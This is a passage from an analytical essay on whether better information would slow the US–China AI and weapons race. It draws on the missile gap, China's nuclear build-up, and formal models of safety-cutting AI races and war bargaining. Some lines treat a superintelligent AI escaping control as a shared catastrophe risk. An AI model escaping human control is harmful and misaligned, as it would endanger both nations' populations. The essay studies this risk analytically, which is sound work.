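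The planner would buy it at any probability above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, so a planner who doubts the drones exist but can't rule them out would still buy it. The threshold falls as the potential damage rises. If losing would cause $1 trillion in damage, the threshold would be 0.5%.

Some American leaders talk about AI as if the stakes were that high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Advocates of the hydrogen bomb used similar language around 1950. One of them wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got it first.

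Worst-case planning can also change how a race develops. Jervis argues that when defenders have the advantage, each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it, so the race dies down. In the table below, each side adds 80 cents of spending for every dollar the other adds. In the last column, each side follows the same rule but overestimates the other's increase by half, so it adds 80% of $1.50, or $1.20.

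| Step | Accurate estimates, $ billion | Each overestimates by half, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States spends more | 10 | 10 |
| China responds | 8 | 12 |
| United States responds | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| China responds | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| United States responds | 4.1 | 20.7 |

With accurate estimates, the steps never total more than $50 billion. With estimates that are 50% too high, spending grows until one side runs out of money or changes policy. These numbers are invented, and real governments don't follow a fixed rule, but overestimating a rival by half is a fairly ordinary mistake.

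### The Beijing parade

On 3 September 2025 China marked the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War with a military parade. Seven types of uncrewed aircraft appeared in public for the first time, along with submarine drones and new intercontinental missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *China’s New Missiles, Drones and Carrier Aircraft Test U.S. Intelligence Capacity* (2025). Lorries carried the aircraft past, so foreign analysts did not see them fly.

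According to The New York Times, the parade led the Pentagon to press companies to hurry and Anduril to begin building the Fury, its drone wingman for fighter jets, three months early. On this account, officials concluded from an ambiguous signal, the parade, that they were behind.

The dates weaken the idea that the Fury was a response to the parade. The US Air Force had narrowed its competition for such an aircraft to Anduril and General Atomics by April 2024, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Anduril announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to start production there in July 2026, as Defense News (2026) reported. The Fury first flew at the end of October 2025, far too soon after the parade to have been designed in response.

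Anduril also had a commercial reason to start early. When Anduril opened the production line in March 2026, the Air Force had not yet chosen between the two companies, and the winner would build at least 100 aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. A working factory could only help Anduril's bid, and the company won a production contract in June. The parade can therefore explain at most three months, and perhaps less, of a programme already well under way. The officials' pessimism may have had more influence on the Pentagon's later request for $54 billion for autonomous systems, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the war in Ukraine.

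The factory then became a signal to China. In March, Anduril showed reporters a largely empty building with 22 workstations and about 30 workers (*Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). The company said it was aiming for 50 aircraft a year and hoped to reach 150, although it had no orders for that many. A Chinese planner using the lower rate would expect 150 aircraft after three years, while one planning for the worst would expect 450. The factory finished its first aircraft in late July.

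### China's fear for its nuclear missiles

Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found that military researchers worry American AI could make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

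Speed matters because many Chinese missiles sit on lorries that can drive away. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and an American missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. If the Americans need 30 minutes to decide, the launcher has 45 minutes to move and could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If they need only 90 seconds, it has 16.5 minutes and could be anywhere within 11 kilometres, an area of about 380. (Roads and hills would reduce both figures.)

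The researchers are partly right, because the area shrinks by a factor of more than seven. But 380 square kilometres is still too much for one warhead to cover. To be confident of hitting the launcher, the Americans would have to track it continuously and steer the weapon towards it in flight.

The same studies help explain why a country that fears losing its missiles might want many more of them. China has about 620 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists count that Stanciuc cites. If a first strike destroyed 90% of them, 62 would survive. If better tracking raised that to 98%, only about 12 would survive, and China would need 3,100 warheads for 62 to survive. These percentages are again invented, but they show how a small improvement in American tracking, or just the fear of one, can seem to justify a very large increase in weapons.

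China has responded more modestly so far. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Many forecasters expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Stanciuc adds that China is testing AI to help its missiles get past defences, and Yuan (2026) describes Chinese interest in using AI for nuclear command and communications.

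The Pentagon also believes that China is developing the ability to fire back before incoming missiles land. According to a summary of its findings by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can detect a launch within about 90 seconds, and a warning can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. (The match with the other 90 seconds is a coincidence.)

Jervis's second variable separates these responses fairly well. He saw submarine missiles as mainly retaliatory, because those of his day were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines. Missiles in silos can be used for retaliation or a first strike. An American planner who sees 320 silos, but not the fear that led China to build them, may conclude that China wants the ability to strike first. That strengthens the case for better American tracking of Chinese missiles, which is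 what originally worried the Chinese researchers.

This cycle began before AI became a factor. Chinese scholars wrote in 2018 and 2019 that precise conventional weapons and better American sensors could threaten China's nuclear forces, according to a Jamestown Foundation analysis. Outside researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite photographs in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. AI has made China's worry worse, and Jacob Stokes of CNAS told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to it.

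The fear may also be excessive. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall et al., thinks that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers, and that even an AI far more intelligent than people would struggle to overcome them. Even if he is right, Washington can't easily reassure Beijing. To prove that its software can't find the launchers, Washington would have to show what the software can find, and China would then know how to hide them better. Some American officials may also prefer to leave China worried.

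### The missile gap

The best-known example of worst-case planning from bad estimates is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had very few photographs of possible missile sites when they issued a series of joint estimates.

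| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 | Between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100, then 500 | 1960, then 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Already in place |

Even the last estimate was too high. The Soviet Union had four operational launchers, at Plesetsk, and a couple of pads at its test range that crews might have used in a war. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

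Satellite photographs settled the question of how large the Soviet missile force was. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all earlier flights of the U-2 spy plane combined. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, so analysts could look for launch pads along the railway lines. After a year of photographs, they had found very few. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that the missile force was small.

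Meanwhile the United States had been building missiles. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. Partly in response, the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had built up to about 1,500 intercontinental launchers by 1972.

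McNamara said in a 1967 speech that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is probably the best testimony that uncertainty drives arms races, though he was explaining his own decisions and had a reason to blame the intelligence.

The dates also complicate McNamara's account. The first Minutemen entered service in late 1962, a year after the September 1961 estimate found no missile gap, so the buildup continued after one reason for it had gone. The Air Force wanted several times as many missiles as it got, and the final number was partly a compromise with the generals and their supporters in Congress. McNamara was careful to speak of Soviet plans, because the satellites that counted launchers in 1961 could not show how many there would be in 1965.

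Jack Shanahan has warned that the US and China could both field untested AI systems because each suspects the other of hiding something. The missile gap, a similar error, produced too many weapons of a kind that engineers knew how to test, whereas a false alarm about AI could produce weapons that don't work properly.

In other ways the comparison with missiles is too optimistic. American analysts knew what a Soviet launcher would look like, and within about a year they could count launchers with a new kind of camera, but no camera can measure what software can do. American errors about missiles all ran in one direction, so a sceptic could have corrected for them, while errors about AI run both ways, as Eric Schmidt's underestimate of China showed. The missile race also depended on government money, which Congress could have withheld once it knew the truth, whereas investors fund frontier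 models without waiting for a Pentagon estimate.

### Is the race partly a fiction?

Some researchers think Washington has misjudged China's aims as well as its capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". That advantage would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence.

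China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The government's economic planners compare AI to steam engines and electricity. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

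American companies have had commercial reasons to talk about a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when his company was facing regulation over its handling of personal data. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety tests ran a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. As Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

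Jervis noted this problem in one sentence, writing that even peaceful states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake.

The evidence about China is good on public policy but weaker on anything secret. A government racing in secret would not announce it in a five-year plan, but it would need a lot of chips in one place, which satellites have some chance of spotting. Transformer also discloses an interest in the subject. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and supported several of the organisations that shaped President Biden's policy on China.

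The argument's main weakness as an account of the military rivalry is that it concerns the race to AGI. The PLA is buying drone-swarm software and targeting systems whether or not Chinese leaders believe in AGI. They can regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and still want it in their weapons.

Even critics of the race story accept parts of it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real but questions the idea of a finish line with a permanent prize. An essay for the Lowy Institute also rejects the finish line, but it describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and argues that both countries need to do well from AI over the long run. Rendall et al. write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see this as a reason for the United States to avoid provoking China, which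 could change its mind.

Beijing might change its mind because of what Americans say, and announcing a race is a fairly clear signal. In the opening line of an AI plan published in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration said that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai remarked that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

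Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for racing depends on the assumption that somebody else is racing or soon will be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any American government project spend heavily on finding out how far China has really got, because a false belief in a close race could push the project's leaders into taking dangerous risks. A May 2026 essay on Lawfare argues that racing could also be self-defeating, because AI knowledge leaks so quickly through copying and distillation that a country racing ahead often speeds up its rivals.

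More intelligence would help officials who are honestly mistaken about China's aims, but it would have less effect on people who benefit from the mistake. China's AI plans have always been available for anyone in Washington to read.

### What would remain with perfect information

Even if each government could see everything the other's models, drones and commanders could do, they would still disagree about Taiwan. The security dilemma explains why states that are content with the status quo might arm against each other, but China wants to govern Taiwan and the United States sells it weapons. Jervis makes a similar point about the 1930s, when Britain and France adopted a fairly unthreatening posture and it did not help, because Germany was not content. With perfect information, American and Chinese planners might know how many drones they needed, but they would still conclude that they needed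 some.

Large projects can also continue after the fear that started them has passed. The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944, Allied scientists following the armies into Europe found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The American work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost the only person to leave because of the news.

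Prestige would also remain a motive. The Beijing parade marked an anniversary for a domestic audience, and would have been worth holding even if no American analyst had watched.

If the US and China had perfect information about each other's capabilities, the contest in frontier models would change least. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers if China had no AI industry. Perfect information might remove one of their arguments against regulation, though they would probably find others.

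Drone programmes would probably continue too, but with less panic. Anduril might have opened its factory in July instead of March, and a Chinese planner would be preparing for the aircraft the Air Force had actually ordered. If the earlier arithmetic holds, the savings could be large over several rounds of response.

China's nuclear build-up probably depends most on what each side can learn, but more information might not slow it. Chinese planners could stop at fewer warheads if they knew that American software cannot find their mobile launchers, but they would build faster if they learned that the worst case is true and it can.

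## Whether better information slows a race: the formal models

In two of the three formal models below, better information can make an arms race more dangerous. Game theorists have used such models to examine the argument that if states arm because they cannot see what a rival has, better information should calm the race. Robert McNamara thought better information would have limited the American missile buildup. In a formal model, the theorist specifies what each side wants, knows and can do, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. These models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

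### A race that the stronger team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

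A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

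s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, which would be worth no more to it than staying behind. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 lowers the risk to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

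Those figures are for known leads. The next table averages the risk over all the capabilities two teams might have, using the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.8. A larger µ means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 1 | Risk of disaster, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 37.5% | 0% |
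| Its own capability only | 63% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 59% | 35% |

Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, so half the time cutting safety only endangers a win it would have had anyway. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones have a reason to take more risk. With µ = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.11, while the strongest possible team chooses 0.56.

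Learning the rival's capability as well can make the race safer or more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, but if they know both capabilities, the winner is reckless when the two are close, however strong the teams are. With µ = 1, there is a 4% chance that both capabilities are below 0.2 and a 36% chance that they are within 0.2 of each other. Raising µ to 2 cuts the first chance by three quarters, to 1%, but the second by only about half, to 19%. This is why public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge in the first column and more dangerous in the second. The claim in the paper's abstract that the danger grows the more teams know about each other is therefore a little too strong.

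The model leaves out luck and deals between teams. It assumes that no team can improve its capability and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes, oddly, that a team knows nothing about its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this by pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now, though developers still struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

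### Adding luck

The strongest team doesn't always win a real technology race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier set-up but let the weaker side win sometimes. If one state leads the other by L in performance (capability minus safety), its chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × L))

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states act safely.

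Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard would have to take enormous risks for a small chance of winning. States that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. Public knowledge (both states know both capabilities) is more dangerous than private knowledge (each knows only its own) only when the second effect is larger, which requires a highly decisive race. In the paper's worked example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. A state that doesn't know its own capability never takes more risk on average than one that does.

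High decisiveness alone does not make publishing capabilities riskier. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, where public knowledge was still the safer of the two at µ = 1. Under their formulas, public knowledge becomes the riskier at a µ of about 1.5 when enmity is 0.8, and about 2.5 when enmity is only 0.2. So publishing capabilities raises the risk if the race is decisive, the rivals are hostile, and skill matters a good deal more than cutting corners, and lowers it otherwise.

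Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and in secret, and went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. (Calculations had shown this to be very unlikely.)

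Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical case for each combination of gap and information.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Public information | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Sputnik is the best fit. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet lead became public, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

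The paper presents these cases as illustrations, not a test. They mostly concern how fast or how much a state built, whereas the model is about how much safety it gave up. The missile gap is an awkward example of a state reacting to being behind, because the Americans turned out to be ahead.

The states in this model also can't bluff, spy or choose what to reveal, and they agree on how decisive the race is. One extension lets the loser cause a disaster too. That makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

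### When the doubt is about motives

Both models so far assume that each side knows what the other wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models the opposite problem, a version of the security dilemma in which each of two states knows what the weapons can do but not how much the other wants them. Each state decides whether to build a new weapon without seeing the other's choice, and its payoffs are as follows.

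| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | g − c |
| Refrain | −d | 0 |

A state loses d if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and gains g if it is the only one armed. The cost of building, c, differs between states, and each state knows only its own. It includes politics as well as money, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low c. A state whose cost is below g builds regardless of what its rival does. Any other state would prefer that neither builds, but will build if it is sure enough that its rival will.

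Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, that g is 5 and that d is 120. Only 5% of states are then bent on building. A state that expects its rival to build with probability p will build if

c < 5(1 − p) + 120p

Both governments know that p is at least 5%, so any state with a cost below 10.75 builds as a precaution. Both can work this out, which puts p at about 11%, and now states with costs of up to 17 build. Repeating the step raises p to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. These are steps in each government's reasoning, not rounds of spending. Both states build for certain, although there is a 90% chance that neither is bent on building. Both would still build even if only one state in a thousand were bent on it.

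The chain continues until every state builds whenever F(c) × d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of states with costs below c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if few enough states have low costs. Suppose that only 1% of states have costs below 10 and only 25% have costs below 50. With the same g and d, restraint is then possible, with about 0.3% of states building.

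Talk can also stop the chain, even when it commits nobody to anything. This is surprising, because every state wants its rival to refrain and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a simple arrangement, in which tough states admit that they are tough and the rest say they are peaceful, always ends in an arms race. They found a less obvious one that works:

- States with high costs, about 64% of them in the example, say they are doves and mean it.
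- States with the lowest costs, about 21%, also say they are doves, but they are lying and will build.
- States in between, about 15%, say they are hawks. They care most about matching whatever the rival does, and this message removes the doubt.

If both states claim to be hawks, each knows that the other is not among the most aggressive, and neither builds. If one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both build. If both claim to be doves, the honest ones do not build, even though the other state may be lying. They accept that risk because the in-between states have identified themselves, so fewer of the remaining "doves" are likely to build.

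In the example, both states refrain from arming 43% of the time with talk and never without it. In another 27% of cases, one state lies and arms alone. Talk works better when fewer states are determined to build. If g is 1 instead of 5, both refrain 63% of the time, and if it is 0.1, they do so 85% of the time. Talk can also fail completely, because the model always has another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear.

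Reliable knowledge of motives slows a race much more than talk does. The table below uses the original numbers and assumes that the states settle on the most peaceful equilibrium described in the paper.

| What the states know about motives | Chance that both refrain |
|---|---|
| Only their own | 0% |
| Their own, plus what talk reveals | 43% |
| One state's cost is public | 85% |
| Both states' costs are public | 90% |

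Most of the benefit comes from making one state's motives public. If its rival can see that the state doesn't want to build, the rival has no reason to build as a precaution, and the two don't start building out of fear of each other.

Talk has a mixed historical record. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval agreement that limited Hitler's fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and Hitler later broke it. The United States and the Soviet Union may have been two honest doves when they agreed to the 1963 test ban. A government can't use Baliga and Sjöström's model to tell which kind of dove it is facing. The model also treats arming as a single yes-or-no decision. If the gain from being ahead is large enough, most states will build regardless and talk is useless.

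### Capability and intentions

The three models are consistent because they concern different information. In the first two, each side knows that the other wants to win and learns how strong the other is. In the third, each side learns whether the other wants to arm. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a state take more risks, but the state has a reason to hold back if it learns that the rival would rather not arm.

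Real evidence often carries information about both capability and intent. China's new missile silos, for example, are good evidence of capability but could not settle what China intends.

The size of the capability gap also matters. When it is large, publishing capabilities usually helps in the first two models, because the laggard sees that it can't win by taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard also waits until it catches up, but a very hostile one may not. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, whether this bargain avoids a race depends on the size of the gap.

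### Later models and an experiment

Newer models add a third kind of information, about what a rival is doing now. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could destroy both. Each firm would stop if the other did, but it learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, and it suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if detection is too slow, and it is the only equilibrium if the firms trust each other too little.

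Faster detection can even make things worse over a middle range of speeds. In one example, each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at only about 8%. With fairly slow detection, the firms can still both stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection rules this out, because each firm would now rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection must then become about four times faster again before stopping first is worth the risk. If each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 5%, no speed of detection is enough.

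A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to keep to a safe pace. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result because they model a single contest, with no later round in which to punish a rival for speeding up, while the firms here respond to each other over time. Both papers are about companies but note in footnotes that their results might apply to the United States and China.

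*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a common speed limit. With illustrative inputs, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists, while under a common limit they would take 69 months. If every laboratory published its findings at once, they would slow to the same pace without a limit, because none could get ahead. But publishing gives rivals the technology itself rather than just telling them how good it is. Safety audits, which leave the technology secret and set no speed limit, don't slow the race in Gan's model.

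Uncertainty about the technology might also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for winning as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but replaces decisiveness with uncertainty. It argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. However, in the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the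 player's next move would be unsafe by about 80%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was a significant predictor in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and the researchers had not planned these tests in advance. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. Most importantly, the experiment didn't vary what players knew about each other, so it can't show whether hiding the score would have made them more careful.

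### Which assumptions fit the United States and China

The first two formal models fit frontier AI systems better than weapons. A superintelligent system that escaped control could harm both countries, as in the models, but a drone that hits the wrong target mainly harms the people near it. The trade-off between speed and safety is realistic in both cases. Hegseth's strategy openly accepts this trade-off by ranking the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

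The two countries' best AI models are probably close, with most estimates putting China three to ten months behind. If the race were decisive, that would put them in the dangerous range of the first two formal models. The evidence that it is decisive is not strong. Chinese laboratories have repeatedly caught up with American releases within months, partly by copying, which suggests that a small lead does little to determine the outcome. But leaders act on what they believe, and a president who declares that whoever wins AI wins is describing a very decisive race. If both governments came to believe that, publishing exact capabilities could do harm even if the belief were wrong.

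Treating each country as one team also oversimplifies, since several American companies are racing each other. With five teams instead of two, and µ = 1, the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model rises to roughly 75–80% whatever the teams know. Better information about China would do little to reduce the risk from competition among American companies. Governments would also struggle to keep information at the level a model recommends because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, racing encourages secrecy.

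Baliga and Sjöström's model applies only where both governments would prefer mutual restraint. That is plausible for AI that neither could control, but less so for drones around Taiwan, where their aims conflict.

Where the model fits, information about intentions is probably more useful than another benchmark score. The PLA deliberately withholds some of this information by keeping its definition of "intelligentized" war vague. Publishing a clear doctrine might help, but a government that planned to violate the doctrine could publish it too.

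## How misjudged capabilities could lead to a crisis or an attack

A war destroys lives and property that both sides could have saved by agreeing beforehand to the terms the fighting eventually produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments so often fail to reach such an agreement. Bad information alone can't explain it, because two governments that disagreed about who would win could share what they knew, and both would gain if that spared them a war.

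Fearon's main answer is that each government has private information about its own strength and a reason to misstate it. A weak state may win concessions by looking strong, and a strong one may want to look weak if its plans depend on surprise. Each knows that the other has these motives, so neither believes what the other says about its strength.

### When no division satisfies both sides

Suppose A and B are arguing over something worth 100 to each. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything. If both think A has a 50% chance of winning, each expects (0.5 × 100) − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war. The range of such divisions shrinks as their estimates move apart.

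| A's chance of winning, as A sees it | A's chance of winning, as B sees it | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 60% | 45% | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 70% | 40% | 60 | 50 | 110 |

In the last row, the two sides together need 110 but have only 100 to share, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever their estimates differ by more than their combined war losses as a share of the stake, which is 20 percentage points here. If each side's war losses were 40, the estimates would have to differ by more than 80 points.

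Fearon's best historical case is the Russo-Japanese War. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders were almost certain that their army would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better spies and knew how much their army had improved, but they could not use this knowledge to bargain. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and any evidence detailed enough to convince them might have revealed the plan of attack. Japan attacked in February 1904 and won the war.

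Rivals almost always hide things from each other, yet they seldom fight. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, therefore argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war follows when they are present depends much on chance. Fearon's model shows how a war could start between two governments that would both prefer a deal, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is.

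### A crisis over Taiwan

If Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan and American forces were on their way, Chinese planners would know which American ports and railways their hackers had already broken into, and American planners would know which Chinese networks their models could enter. Neither side would know what access the other had, which would tend to make both too optimistic. Neither could correct the other's estimate without revealing its own secret access, and because the two countries' AI-enabled forces have never fought each other, neither could check its estimate against past battles.

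A careful government would allow for surprises, and the published evidence suggests that Chinese specialists are more doubtful than confident about the PLA's AI. China's leaders may receive more optimistic assessments, however. The prospect of nuclear war also leaves more room for a deal, because it makes the expected harm from fighting enormous. But in the model, that harm counts relative to the value of the stake, so it weighs less for a government that cares intensely about Taiwan.

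War can also start when both sides agree about who would win. In another version of Fearon's model, a state takes as much as it thinks its rival will tolerate, and sometimes guesses wrong. Beijing could estimate American drones perfectly and still quarantine Taiwan in the mistaken belief that Washington would only protest.

An advantage to striking first further narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If attacking first raised either side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, each would need at least 55 of the 100 at stake to stay peaceful, so no split could satisfy both. Cyber weapons may create this kind of advantage, because a hidden way into a railway's computers is most useful before the railway discovers it. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders greatly overrated the value of attacking first in July 1914, but even then they did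 not conclude that one side would always want to attack.

A wargame in July 2026 tested some of these decisions. Members of Congress played through a Taiwan crisis that included a few AI-related attacks, such as the use of stolen credentials and interference with logistics. According to Defense One (2026), the players had to judge whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Moving them could do both, because ships sent to defend Taiwan also bring weapons within range of China.

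In another game, CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington in a crisis set in summer 2027. An AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten areas of attack, including ports, airports and freight rail. The game is a good way to show American officials what they would have to leave undefended, but it is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do, because the agent could not learn from operations that nobody had detected.

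### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon attributes such attacks to states' inability to make promises their rivals can trust, a problem that can arise even when both sides have perfect information.

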